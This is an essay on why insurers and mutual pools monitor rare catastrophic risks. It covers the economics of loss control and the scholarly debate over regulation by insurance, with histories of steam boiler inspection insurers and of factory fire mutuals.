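# Insurers and Mutual Pools as Long-Term Monitors of Rare Disasters

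## Why an insurer might keep watching when nothing goes wrong

Most of an insurer's work is financial. It collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who have losses. Some insurers also send engineers into factories, test equipment, write safety standards and turn away customers who ignore them. This work is part of loss control, which is anything an insurer does to make accidents rarer or smaller. Insurers of boilers, factories and nuclear power stations have kept it up for decades, including long periods with few or no accidents. The usual explanation, that these insurers must pay for accidents, is plausible but incomplete, because many other insurers also pay for accidents but inspect very little.

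### The trouble with quiet years

Inspections are hard to justify when the accident they are meant to prevent almost never happens. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, nearly all of it to the neighbours, and a yearly inspection costing $200,000 halves that chance. Over thirty years, a manager who pays for the inspection has a 98.5% chance of never seeing the accident, compared with 97% for a manager who cancels it. Cancelling also saves the firm $6 million in inspection costs over that time.

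Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) quotes John Downer's argument in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that managers stay in their posts for only a few years and answer to quarterly earnings, so it is hard to hold them accountable for preventing a very rare accident, however bad. Trout also surveys behavioural research which finds that people often treat a very small probability as zero and judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, so they may underestimate the risk of a disaster after a decade without one.

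In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out that public agencies have limited resources for monitoring complicated industries and that nobody pays regulators by results. An official defending an inspection programme to a legislature also has the same unhelpful figures to present as the plant manager has before a board.

Once an insurer has sold a policy, its own money is at risk, and forty years without an accident do not reduce the amount it has promised to pay if one happens.

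### What a policy covers and what it leaves out

A policy rarely covers all of a loss. The customer pays the first part, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. The customer also bears losses above the limit until its assets run out, after which they fall on the victims or the state. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so the insurer that issued the policy may keep only part of the risk.

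Insurance works best with many uncorrelated risks. Molk explains in *Barriers to Insurance Innovation* that adding such risks to a portfolio makes its total losses more predictable, so an insurer can charge only a little more than the losses it expects. A $10 billion accident does not average out this way, so insurers use low limits, exclusions and reinsurance to reduce what they would lose if it happened.

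Moral hazard means that an insured party has less reason to take care because someone else will pay. According to Trout, its size depends mainly on the policy limit, since more cover leaves the customer with less to lose.

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, and so too little reason to prevent it. This problem can arise without insurance. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant is worth $300 million. A $10 billion claim would cost the owner only $300 million, so halving the chance of the accident is worth $150,000 a year to the owner. The inspection costs $200,000, so a rational owner would skip it.

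### Who keeps the money when losses fall

If inspections work, claims fall, and somebody ends up with the difference. Who that is depends on who owns the insurer.

When a stock insurer saves money by preventing losses, its shareholders keep the savings, at least until the company cuts its premiums. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, so they get the savings back as lower premiums or a refund. That gives them a reason to want inspections, including inspections of each other. Trout reports broad agreement among scholars that mutuals create less moral hazard than stock insurers and are better at preventing losses. He also says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals. He credits the shared interests of owners and customers, peer pressure among members, and better information about what members are doing.

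An insurance pool is a group of insurers that jointly cover a risk too large for any one of them. Members split the premiums and the claims, so each keeps only its share of any saving. A member with 2% of the $10 billion risk would expect to save only $100,000 a year, so it would not pay for a $200,000 inspection alone. The pool has to arrange it once and spread the cost. (When regulators approve or compel such a pool because the ordinary market offers no cover, it is a joint underwriting association.)

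A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, and a pure captive insures only that firm or its group. The group therefore keeps the saving and decides whether to inspect. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that pure captives lack the independence to be a real check on their parents. That seems right, because a firm that neglects rare disasters does not get an independent view of them from a subsidiary it owns.

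### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting an insurer to keep watching rests on four claims:

1. The insurer bears the loss.
2. It can see the risk.
3. It can change what the insured party does.
4. It keeps enough of the saving to pay for the effort.

All four conditions have to hold. An insurer that bears the loss but cannot tell a safe plant from a dangerous one can only charge everyone more. Even if it assesses the danger perfectly, customers will ignore its reports if it has no leverage over them.

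Once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer bears any covered loss, so it saves money whenever such a loss is prevented during the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue make this point in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of their article. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, which may be much less than the harm done, and lawyers can sometimes reduce that amount for less money than engineers would need to prevent the harm. Trout gives an example from cyber insurance. After some breaches, insurers supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because written findings might become evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's expected payments, but the policyholder learns nothing about how to prevent the next breach.

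**Seeing the risk.** The theory of moral hazard assumes that customers know more about their own carefulness than insurers do. In their Cato Institute version, Ben-Shahar and Logue accept this but add that customers often don't know how much difference a given precaution makes, which insurers routinely calculate. Pollution insurers, for instance, send engineers to check how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. For common accidents, insurers can also use claims records, which they pool through shared rating bureaus. For a 1 in 1,000 accident, few such records exist, so an insurer has to work out from the engineering how a failure might happen. Trout finds that insurers do build such models for catastrophic risks, where waiting for data could ruin them, though at first they often prefer to leave the market.

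An insurer can influence how customers behave by charging careless ones more, making cover conditional on a safety standard, offering advice, refusing to sell, or refusing to pay a customer who broke the terms. Refusing to sell is a strong threat where people cannot operate without a policy. Most home buyers, for example, need a mortgage, and lenders will not grant one without homeowners insurance (Logue 2015, *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*). The threat is weak if a customer can go without cover or set up a captive, an insurer that it owns. Giving advice carries a risk, since a court may hold an insurer liable for safety services it performs badly. Trout notes that this can discourage insurers from offering them.

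Safety measures often benefit people who did not pay for them. A fire-resistant house also protects the house next door, but its owner gets nothing for that. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole street benefits from the lower risk to both houses. Car insurers discount premiums, often by 20%, for drivers who fit a hidden tracking device called Lojack. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so the device also protects other cars, including some that the same insurer covers. The smaller an insurer's market share, the more of this benefit goes to its rivals.

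### The arithmetic of one inspection

Inspecting the chemical plant lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 0.001 to 0.0005. An insurer with a policy limit of *L* therefore expects to save 0.0005 × *L* a year by inspecting. It will pay for the inspection if that saving is more than $200,000, which requires a policy limit above $400 million.

| Policy limit | Insurer's expected yearly saving | Does a $200,000 inspection pay? | Society's expected yearly saving |
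|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50,000 | No | $5 million |
| $500 million | $250,000 | Yes | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $5 million | Yes | $5 million |

The inspection is worth $5 million a year to society, or 25 times its price, whatever the policy's terms. An insurer with a $100 million limit has no reason to order it, even though it knows the same facts about the plant as the other insurer and can send the same engineer.

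Reinsurance can also undo the result. If the insurer with the $500 million limit passes 60% of the risk to reinsurers, it has $200 million of its own at stake and expects an inspection to save it only $100,000. It stops inspecting unless the reinsurers share the cost or insist that it continue. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. This is hearsay, but it offers some rough support for the idea that size matters. The threshold in a real case would depend on what the inspection costs and how much it helps.

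The judgment-proof owner, worth $300 million, would not voluntarily buy the $500 million policy, because a $10 billion claim would bankrupt it with or without the cover. Trout therefore thinks that only a legal requirement will get such firms to buy insurance. Under a requirement, the owner would pay a yearly premium that reflects the risk of losses up to the policy's limit, and either the insurer would inspect or the owner would do so to get a lower premium.

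The insurer keeps its $250,000 until it resets the premium or the customer leaves. Competition passes most of the benefit to the customer, but it need not end the yearly inspections. On the $500 million policy, an insurer that does not inspect must charge at least $500,000 a year to cover its expected claims. One that inspects needs $250,000 for claims and $200,000 for the inspection, so it can quote $450,000 and win the business. Any rival that drops the inspection has to charge more. With the $100 million limit, however, cover costs $100,000 without inspection and $250,000 with it, so the insurer that inspects loses the customer.

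Lasting improvements are harder to finance. Suppose an insurer with a $500 million limit pays $1 million for a redesign that permanently halves the chance of an accident. The redesign reduces its expected claims by $250,000 a year, so it needs four years to recover the money. If the policy runs for one year and the customer then moves to a competitor, the insurer has lost $750,000 and the competitor benefits from the lower risk. A mutual whose members stay for decades is much less likely to lose money this way, as is an insurer with no competitors.

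### The dispute over "regulation by insurance"

Legal scholars have argued for years about how far any of this amounts to private safety regulation. Ben-Shahar and Logue, the best-known defenders of the idea, claim that insurers can reduce moral hazard, contrary to the textbook view that insurance creates it. They also claim that insurers sometimes regulate conduct better than government does. In their account, insurance turns the vague threat of a lawsuit into a specific list of things to do, and insurers have both the expertise and a reason to use it.

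They emphasize prices. A regulator must decide whether to require a device for everyone, while an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each customer decide, so that those who can install it cheaply do so. An insurer that sets its premiums wrongly loses money and may go out of business, whereas an agency that misjudges a danger bears no such loss. They concede that insurers are not always the better regulators and that the profit motive will not fix everything.

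Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 with *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but object that insurance created it, so an insurer that reduces it is mostly limiting damage of its own making. To count as prevention, an insurer's efforts would have to push losses below what they would have been without insurance, and they think insurers face daunting obstacles in doing that. They are therefore sceptical of proposals to tackle police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks or harm from AI by making people buy insurance. They also deny that deductibles are a tool of insurance, since a deductible is the part of the loss that nobody has insured. Trout thinks this is a fair point but misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

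Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ben-Shahar and Logue say they compare insurers with government, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare a world with insurance to the same world without it. An insurer could easily do better than a badly funded agency and still leave its customers more careless than they would have been uninsured.

Trout's term for what is at issue is the net regulatory effect: the reduction in harm that remains after subtracting the moral hazard created by insurance from the insurer's loss control. His baseline is the care that firms would take with no insurance, when only markets, liability and self-interest act on them. (Trout works for a company that provides insurance for AI risks. He says it did not fund this research.)

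Two owners of the same chemical plant show why the baseline matters. The first has $20 billion and no insurance. An accident would cost it the full $10 billion, so it pays for the inspection, and the yearly risk is 1 in 2,000. It then buys full cover and, with no money of its own at stake, stops inspecting. The insurer sends its own engineer, and the risk returns to 1 in 2,000. The net regulatory effect is zero even though the insurer inspects the plant, which is the situation Abraham and Schwarcz have in mind. The second owner is the one worth $300 million, which never inspected. When the law makes it buy a $500 million policy, the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that entire reduction is a net regulatory effect.

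So insurance can improve safety only where something had already made people too careless. Trout lists several possible causes besides a shortage of assets, including overconfidence, fierce competition and the expectation of a government bailout. He expects the largest gains with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. People living near a chemical plant, for example, can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, as unhappy customers can with the maker of a dangerous product.

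Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), warn that insurers might act to maintain or increase long-term risks, because a world without risk would have no use for insurance. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this. In the plant example, any single insurer that did so would also give up money this year to protect the whole industry's future sales. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) accepts that lower catastrophe losses should in theory suit insurers, but argues that public policy shapes their incentives and constraints. Neither objection settles how much safer or more dangerous insurance makes a given industry, and neither does Trout's framework, which describes the direction each influence should have but doesn't try to measure its size.

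## Inspection sold with the policy: steam boiler insurers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel that turns water into steam under pressure, and it can wreck a building if it bursts. In the late nineteenth century, factory owners who insured a boiler paid one premium for both inspection and insurance. An engineer examined the boiler from time to time and reported what needed repair. If the boiler exploded anyway, the insurer paid for the damage up to the policy limit.

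Insurance and inspection each make up for a weakness in the other. An insurer that only pays compensation learns about a cracked plate after the explosion. An independent inspector might find the crack in time, but he collects the same fee if he misses it. When the inspector works for the insurer, a missed crack can cost his employer money. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling policies that included inspection in America in 1866. According to the company's *The history of HSB*, its founders saw the insurance as both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

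### How often boilers exploded, and why

Eighteenth-century boilers seldom worked above 10 pounds per square inch and rarely burst. In the nineteenth century engineers adopted pressures above 30 pounds, and owners often left the boilers to untrained men, some of whom put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure further. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, by Bartrip, reports 2 recorded explosions in Britain in the first decade of the century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, though the early counts are almost certainly too low. The explosions of the 1860s killed 710 people. In the United States, 170 boilers exploded in 1880 alone and killed 259 people, by Hartford's count in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

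Even then, most owners never had an explosion. Britain had an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870, so 48 explosions a year meant an annual risk of roughly 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 per boiler. An insurer with 20,000 typical boilers on its books would have seen five to ten explosions a year, giving it plenty of cases to learn from.

It also helped that boilers tend to fail slowly. An engineer who visits once or twice a year can catch gradual decay, though he can't do much to stop someone weighing down the safety valve after he leaves. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* collected 1,046 cases, including ships and locomotives, and gave a cause for 649. In 389 of those, the boiler had worn out or corroded, had been badly built, or had internal tubes that collapsed, usually because they were too weak. Most of the others came from excess pressure or too little water. Marten thought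 a boiler was far more likely to weaken gradually until ordinary pressure burst it than to meet a sudden surge, but many people at the time thought explosions mysterious, and as late as 1866 a jury accepted the theory that steam could break down into an explosive gas. Marten was chief engineer of a company that sold inspections, so he had a reason to favour causes that inspectors could find, but the railway and mining inspectors whose reports he used did not.

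### Manchester: inspectors who had nothing at stake

The first general inspection service for boilers on land did not sell insurance. The engineer William Fairbairn persuaded manufacturers around Manchester to hire inspectors jointly, and their association opened in January 1855 with 271 members. It later became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and received a written report after each inspection. Under the rules, inspectors only gave advice and responsibility stayed with the member, so the association lost no money if a boiler burst after passing inspection.

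Bartrip reports that others set up insurance companies because customers were dissatisfied with inspection that carried no financial responsibility. Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, left in 1858 and a year later became chief engineer of the first of these companies, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, according to Grace's Guide's *Steam Boiler Assurance Co*. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost business, and in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, effectively insuring them.

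However, selling insurance and inspection together didn't ensure that anyone inspected the boiler. Some owners took out a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at risk sometimes decided a visit wasn't worthwhile. At odds of 1 in 2,000, a £100 policy would cost the insurer an average of one shilling a year in claims, while the Manchester association charged thirty shillings a year to inspect a boiler. In 1880 the chief engineer of the association, which competed with the insurers, drew attention to a boiler that had exploded in Halifax. The owner had insured it since 1871, but nobody had examined the inside for more than four years, according to Papers Past's *Steam Boilers*.

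The insurer's stake was also small compared with the harm. Injured workers who sued their employer had little chance of winning, because judges had developed several doctrines that protected employers. For much of the century, the courts also treated public liability insurance as contrary to public policy. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Such an insurer would save money by preventing damage to the engine house, but not by preventing deaths.

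### What Hartford's inspectors did

Hartford had no competitors in the American market for its first seventeen years. Its report for February 1869, which appears in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, illustrates its work. The company had about 2,500 boilers in its care. That month its inspectors examined 332, looked inside 84 and tested 18 by filling them with water under pressure. At that rate, they would have examined each boiler about every seven or eight months but looked inside it only about once every two and a half years.

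The inspectors found 226 defects and considered 26 dangerous. In one boiler, an inspector tapped the plates with a hammer and knocked a hole through. Twenty-two safety valves carried too much weight, and three of these no longer worked. Four boilers were beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them. Hartford said it did not insure a boiler until the boiler was in good repair.

By 1889 the operation was much larger. That November, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers, judged 36 unsafe for further use and found 681 dangerous defects, according to the company's magazine, *The Locomotive*. They examined 39% of the boilers inside and out, whereas in 1869 they had looked inside only a quarter. The number of dangerous defects per hundred boilers had hardly changed, at between seven and eight. That might mean that owners had learned little, inspectors had become stricter,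 or new customers kept arriving with neglected boilers.

Inspectors' power to act on defects varied. The chairman of National Boiler, a British insurer, said in 1870 that his company could not condemn a boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. Some boilers it had rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for internal examinations, which left the insurer to either drop the customer or inspect only the outside. American insurers later gained more power. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* explains that by about 1942, standard policies allowed any representative of the insurer who found a dangerous boiler to suspend cover immediately by written notice. The owner could still run the boiler, but would bear the loss if it burst.

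The fullest record of what inspectors found comes from Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916 that reprints figures from Hartford's magazine. These are some of its entries for 1915:

| Defect | Cases found | Considered dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scale stuck to the metal | 42,673 | 1,557 |
| Internal corrosion | 17,843 | 867 |
| Defective tubes or flues | 15,156 | 6,683 |
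| Defective pressure gauges | 7,958 | 1,050 |
| Overloaded safety valves | 1,489 | 453 |
| No pressure gauge | 40 | 40 |
| All defects, including those not listed here | 178,992 | 22,077 |

Over ten years the inspectors reported 1,685,920 defects and considered 184,240 of them, or 11%, dangerous. Fitch concludes that the inspectors probably prevented some very disastrous explosions. That seems right, but the defect counts are a poor guide to how many. *Steam*, an old reference book on boilers, lists fewer than 200 American boiler explosions in a typical year of the 1880s. Most of the 22,077 dangerous defects found in 1915 would surely not have caused an explosion within the year, even if nobody had fixed them.

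### Where the premium went

Fitch puts the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums. Smith reports that from 1937 to 1941, American stock insurers spent 41.3% of boiler premiums on inspection and 12.3% on claims. For engines, turbines and electrical machinery, they spent 18.1% on inspection and 27.2% on claims. These companies spent more on inspecting boilers and machinery than on inspecting workplaces for workers' compensation insurance, although their boiler and machinery premiums were less than 8% of their workers' compensation premiums.

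Fitch claims that inspecting insured boilers produces a falling loss ratio, and that an insurer that tries to save much on inspection risks a large proportional rise in its losses. Both claims are plausible, and underwriters were well placed to find out whether they were true, but he offers no loss ratios to support either.

Smith's figures allow a rough test of the second claim. An insurer that stopped inspecting would save 41.3% of its premiums, so it would lose money on the change only if claims more than quadrupled, from 12.3% of premiums to over 53.6%. That might have happened with old high-pressure boilers. It seems less likely for low-pressure steel boilers, which were mostly a mild hazard and on which insurers spent 60.4% of premiums on inspection and 2.2% on claims.

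A better explanation is that the customer was buying the inspection for its own sake. A manufacturer would much rather avoid an explosion than receive a cheque after one, as Fitch points out, and he adds that regular inspection also preserved the boiler and the rest of the steam plant. The pricing formula he recommends treats inspection as a separate service:

premium = 25*N* + *L* + 2*M* + 0.10*NM*

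*N* is the number of boilers, *M* is the amount of insurance in thousands of dollars, and *L* adjusts for how far inspectors must travel in the district. The first two terms pay for inspection and overheads, and the last two pay for claims. Insuring one boiler for $5,000 costs $35.50 before the district adjustment. Insuring it for $100,000 costs $235, but the charge for inspection and overheads is still $25.

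Boiler insurers kept inspecting in quiet years because inspections brought in revenue, even though for many customers they could not expect an inspection to save its cost in claims. The risk of a claim still gave them a reason to inspect properly, and that reason grew stronger as policies grew larger. For years, underwriters had considered about $5,000 a suitable amount of insurance for each boiler. By the time Fitch wrote, policies of several hundred thousand dollars were no longer unusual, and they could cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries. In 1905 a boiler explosion and fire in Brockton, Massachusetts, had killed 58 people and caused about $250,000 in property damage.

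### Why the inspections continued

American states and cities gave customers another reason to buy when they began to require periodic inspections and generally let the insurer's engineer do them. Hartford Steam Boiler's *Form 10-K* (1996) explains that many kinds of equipment cannot legally run without a certificate, and that regulators normally accept the insurer's inspection when they issue one. Hartford's inspectors need commissions for this work from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors and from the states. A factory owner in a state that requires inspections has to get one even if no boiler in the county has exploded in living memory.

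Design rules gave inspectors work before a boiler entered service. Hartford's founders had argued that preventing explosions would take better materials and design as well as periodic inspection, and the company says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the usual specifications for American boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began issuing a code for boiler design and construction in the 1910s. The same commission allows an inspector to examine boilers in use and to check new ones against the ASME code. Manufacturers pay Hartford for these checks, and in 1996 it described itself as the largest inspection agency for ASME codes in the world.

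All this supported a permanent staff of engineers, which Hartford then hired out to its competitors. By 1995 more than 100 other insurers had signed agreements under which Hartford took the whole boiler risk in their package policies and did the inspections. Without such an agreement, a small insurer might have kept too little of the risk to justify sending an engineer. Hartford mostly stayed out of voluntary pools, because it generally insured only what it had inspected or had the right to inspect. It bought reinsurance, which usually limited its loss on any one risk to $3 million.

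Hartford is also an exception to Trout's observation that nearly all the well-known cases of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals, because it was a stock company with shares listed in New York. Because it charged for inspections, it didn't have to recover their whole cost from lower claims. Its size probably helped too, since with about 40% of the American market, it would have received a good part of the benefit from any general improvement in boiler design.

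Today Hartford belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re and serves more than five million insured locations in the United States. Its inspectors still carry out certificate inspections, and Hartford Steam Boiler's leaflet *Inspection Services* (2020) offers to help customers work out which ones the law requires. But by the 1990s the business already looked more like ordinary insurance. In the first half of 1994, claims took 46% of premiums, and underwriting and inspection together took 31%, according to Hartford Steam Boiler's accounts (1994). These figures are not directly comparable with Smith's, because by then the company also insured computers, refrigeration and lost profits.

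### Did insurance make boilers safer?

The obvious test is to compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same kind and age, but such figures are hard to find. Bartrip says the British inspecting companies had good safety records, but he thinks private inspection never brought explosions under control because owners could refuse it. In 1870, independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 British boilers, less than 20% of even the lowest estimate of the total.

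The national figures are not conclusive either. British deaths from boiler explosions kept rising for about fifteen years after the Manchester association opened, then fell from about 1870 while the number of boilers grew quickly. Inspection may have contributed, but several other things changed at about the same time. Manufacturers began to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Managers and workers may have become more careful. From 1880 the Employers' Liability Act made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation. Bartrip lists all of these, along with better medical care, but does not try to estimate how much each contributed.

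Electric motors are a weaker explanation for the early improvement. They eventually replaced steam engines in many factories, but as late as about 1916 Fitch wrote that electricity had not seriously affected boiler insurance. Power stations also needed boilers and had an above-average loss ratio.

Railway locomotives come closer to allowing a comparison between private and public inspection, and the evidence favours public law. Most American locomotives had no boiler insurance, and their record was very bad. The federal government then required its approval for the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Fitch, who had no obvious reason to favour government inspection, reports a noticeable fall in explosions. He had only a year or two of figures, so this could have been luck. If it wasn't, inspection can work well without an insurer. The quality of the law would matter,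 though. In 1869 Hartford complained that state and city inspectors were required only to test boilers with water pressure, and so missed scale and corrosion inside.

Witnesses in 1870 suggested that insurance was bought mainly by careful owners, who would have looked after their boilers anyway. Insurers widened the difference between insured and uninsured boilers by refusing the worst ones. An insurer's loss ratio improves by the same amount whether the owner of a dangerous boiler repairs it to get a policy or is turned away and keeps using it, but the neighbours are safer only if it is repaired. Modern studies of insured firms have to deal with the same selection problem.

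The individual cases are more convincing than the totals. An owner whose boiler plate gives way under a hammer probably did not know how thin it was and would have kept using the boiler. Hartford's inspectors judged 36 boilers unsafe in one month of 1889, a rate of more than 400 a year. Not all of them would have exploded, and a few owners may have ignored the advice, but finding and removing boilers in that condition very likely saved lives.

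Private inspection may have made uninsured boilers less safe, at least in Britain. Fairbairn had wanted his association partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", and it seems to have succeeded. When Parliament considered a bill for compulsory inspection in 1869, board members of a boiler insurance company went to London to lobby against it, and its sponsors withdrew it the next month. Bartrip thinks the private inspection service almost certainly delayed government action. The law that Parliament finally passed in 1882 required notice of explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could then order an inquiry. It did not require inspections, so owners could still refuse them, and those who did were the most likely to need them.

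## Standards shared among insurers: factory mutuals and fire underwriters

A boiler insurer could charge each owner for inspecting his boiler, but some fire-prevention work is harder to charge for. If an engineer finds out which machine oils are dangerous, or a city lays a bigger water main, every insurer in the area pays fewer claims, including those that contributed nothing.

*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) reprints an 1883 plan that shows why a single insurer had little reason to pay for protection that would benefit all insurers. Edward Atkinson, the president of a Boston fire insurer, proposed to protect New York's dry goods district by equipping 100 acres of buildings with steam pumps and rooftop hydrants for about $750,000. Insurers collected about $1.5 million a year in premiums there and had been paying more than $1 million a year in claims. Atkinson thought this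 kind of protection would halve the losses. If so, the insurers together would have saved at least $500,000 a year and recovered the cost in eighteen months. An insurer with a tenth of the business that paid for the equipment alone would have saved only about $50,000 a year and needed fifteen years to recover the cost, while its rivals saved the other $450,000 a year without contributing.

Atkinson suggested a new insurer that would charge property owners a separate fee for the pumps. In 1900 he still knew of no city district with a full plan of protection.

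Monopolies, such as the public fire insurers in much of Switzerland, would keep all the savings from their work on fire prevention. American insurers would share those savings with competitors. Some factory owners avoided this problem by insuring each other, and the competing companies set up associations to pay for research and write rules together.

### Mill owners who insured each other

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile mill owner, asked his insurer for a discount because he had made his mill safer from fire. The insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*. Premiums were rising that year for all mill owners, whatever their record of losses, according to the American museum and library Hagley. Allen and other owners who had taken similar precautions then set up a mutual, the predecessor of today's FM. By 1836 the mutual was selling cheaper cover to mills it considered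 low-risk.

Other factory mutuals followed and shared the insurance of large mills. Members paid a premium in advance, at first about three-quarters of what stock insurers charged, and the mutual returned whatever it did not need for claims and expenses. In a bad year it could demand more. Members of Atkinson's company, which opened in 1850, signed notes for five times their premium. No company in the group had to demand more in the next fifty years.

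Atkinson, who became a director in 1865, recalled that until 1878 the president or secretary of a company visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy ran out. The companies had no tables of losses and relied on the memories of two men. Later accounts make the early mutuals sound more thorough. The Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen* credits Allen's company with inspecting every plant annually and installing all the protective devices then available.

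The factory mutuals also refused to insure picker rooms, where machines cleaned raw cotton and wool, because they thought the risk excessive. Mill owners, who probably bore that risk themselves, protected these rooms much better than the rest of the mill, and Atkinson calculated that fires had destroyed a smaller share of the rooms' value than of the rest. That fits Abraham and Schwarcz's complaint that insurance creates the carelessness insurers then have to fight. The evidence is weak, though, because Atkinson's figures may include later years when the mutuals did insure picker rooms.

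After Atkinson became president in 1878, the company cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that it could not bring up to standard. Inspectors began to visit every quarter, and the mutuals shared the cost. Atkinson also compiled figures for each type of factory. Claims had taken over 60% of premiums for one type and 10% for another.

### Lanterns, oil and sprinklers

Atkinson went through the records of past fires and found that broken lanterns had caused many of them. He examined the lanterns in the mills and could not find a safe one. He and a manufacturer took five years to develop a safe, cheap design.

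Another fire had jumped from loom to loom across a long room, so Atkinson suspected the lubricating oil. In a test, 24% of the oil evaporated in ten hours at 140 degrees Fahrenheit, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. Atkinson told the makers of such oils that he would warn his members not to buy them. The makers threatened to sue but changed their methods, and a year later he couldn't find any of the dangerous oil for sale, even for experiments.

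Every factory that bought machine oil benefited from this, whoever insured it, though the factory mutuals covered only about 4% of the country's insured fire risks. The mutuals could be generous partly because their own members gained so much. Several members told Atkinson that over two years they had saved more on oil than they had spent on insurance. The mutuals also gave their building plans and equipment lists free to architects and prospective members. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a short biography, traces their laboratories to 1886. By 1900 the staff in Boston were testing whether rats would gnaw matches and set them alight, and found that they would.

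The biggest change was the automatic sprinkler, which turns on when heat melts a piece of solder. Some of Atkinson's colleagues were sceptical and two firmly opposed it. Atkinson was convinced that the mutual system would break down without sprinklers, because factories were getting larger and their machines faster. In 1880 he told his colleagues to make sprinklers a condition of cover. The mills completed more than half of the installations within ten years and the rest by 1900. Canutesoft's *History of fire sprinkler systems 1881 1888* describes how a sprinkler maker called Parmelee concluded at about the same time that mill owners would not pay for sprinklers unless insurers cut their premiums in return.

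Members of Atkinson's company paid about $1 in advance for every $100 of insurance in its first years and about 85 cents in 1878. Claims over fifty years averaged 16.5 cents, so most of the money could go to expenses and refunds. He expected future claims of 10 cents or less, but that figure was an estimate based on his judgment of which past fires sprinklers would have stopped. A single bad year could also distort any average, since about 130 of the company's 1,927 fires had caused more than 80% of its losses.

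Paper mills provide better evidence. Their losses had been far above average, so the mutuals raised the mills' premiums until the owners corrected the faults in the buildings. The mutuals also set up a new company with paper makers as directors. In the ten years to 1900, Atkinson's company never paid more than $5,000 for a fire at a paper mill.

Sprinklers cost about 1% of the property's value, or $1 per $100. If they cut yearly claims from 16.5 to 10 cents per $100, the savings on claims covered their cost in about fifteen years. The actual time was probably shorter, because the 16.5 cents was a fifty-year average that sprinklers had already lowered in its later years, and because a fire could also stop a profitable business. The owner who paid for the sprinklers also got the mutual's refunds.

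The mutuals would not insure buildings in city centres, because a merchant there could equip his own building perfectly and still lose it to a fire next door.

FM still works this way. FM's *Our organization* describes it as a client-owned mutual that concentrates on commercial property, and Fortune's *Factory Mutual Insurance Company* ranks it among the world's largest insurers of such property. Its engineers inspect insured sites for hazards and recommend improvements, and FM bases its premiums largely on their analysis. It also tests and certifies products such as sprinklers. Its standards, called data sheets, cover subjects including construction, water supply and human error. In a leaflet, FM (2024) offers them to other insurers for use with their own customers.

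### Competing insurers form a board

The main danger for city insurers was conflagration, a fire that spreads across whole districts. Baranoff's *Shaped by Risk* describes how such fires bankrupted waves of insurers. The survivors spread their business over wider areas and began to cooperate.

Stock insurers formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, and prices were an early concern. According to FireRescue1's *Remembering the legacy of the National Board of Fire Underwriters*, agents competed by cutting premiums, so insurers sold too many policies for too little money and could not pay when a large part of a city burned. Solvent companies banded together after each great fire, but the Board struggled to stop them from undercutting one another.

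It had more success with engineering, and electricity was one of the first subjects. Early arc lights used bare wires and caused frequent fires in the mutuals' mills during their first year. Atkinson's experts wrote rules for installing them, and by 1900 his company had not had a considerable loss from electricity. The stock insurers needed similar rules for whole cities. In 1894 an electrical engineer, William Merrill, opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with insurers' money. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, which tests products and lets makers display its mark on those that pass. In 1897 the Board published the first National Electrical Code, after insurers, engineers and the electrical industry agreed to replace several competing sets of rules with one.

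A manufacturer could now design one switch to suit every insurer, much as the ASME code let boiler-makers work to a single design standard. An insurer with only a few customers in a town could look for the UL mark instead of hiring an electrical engineer.

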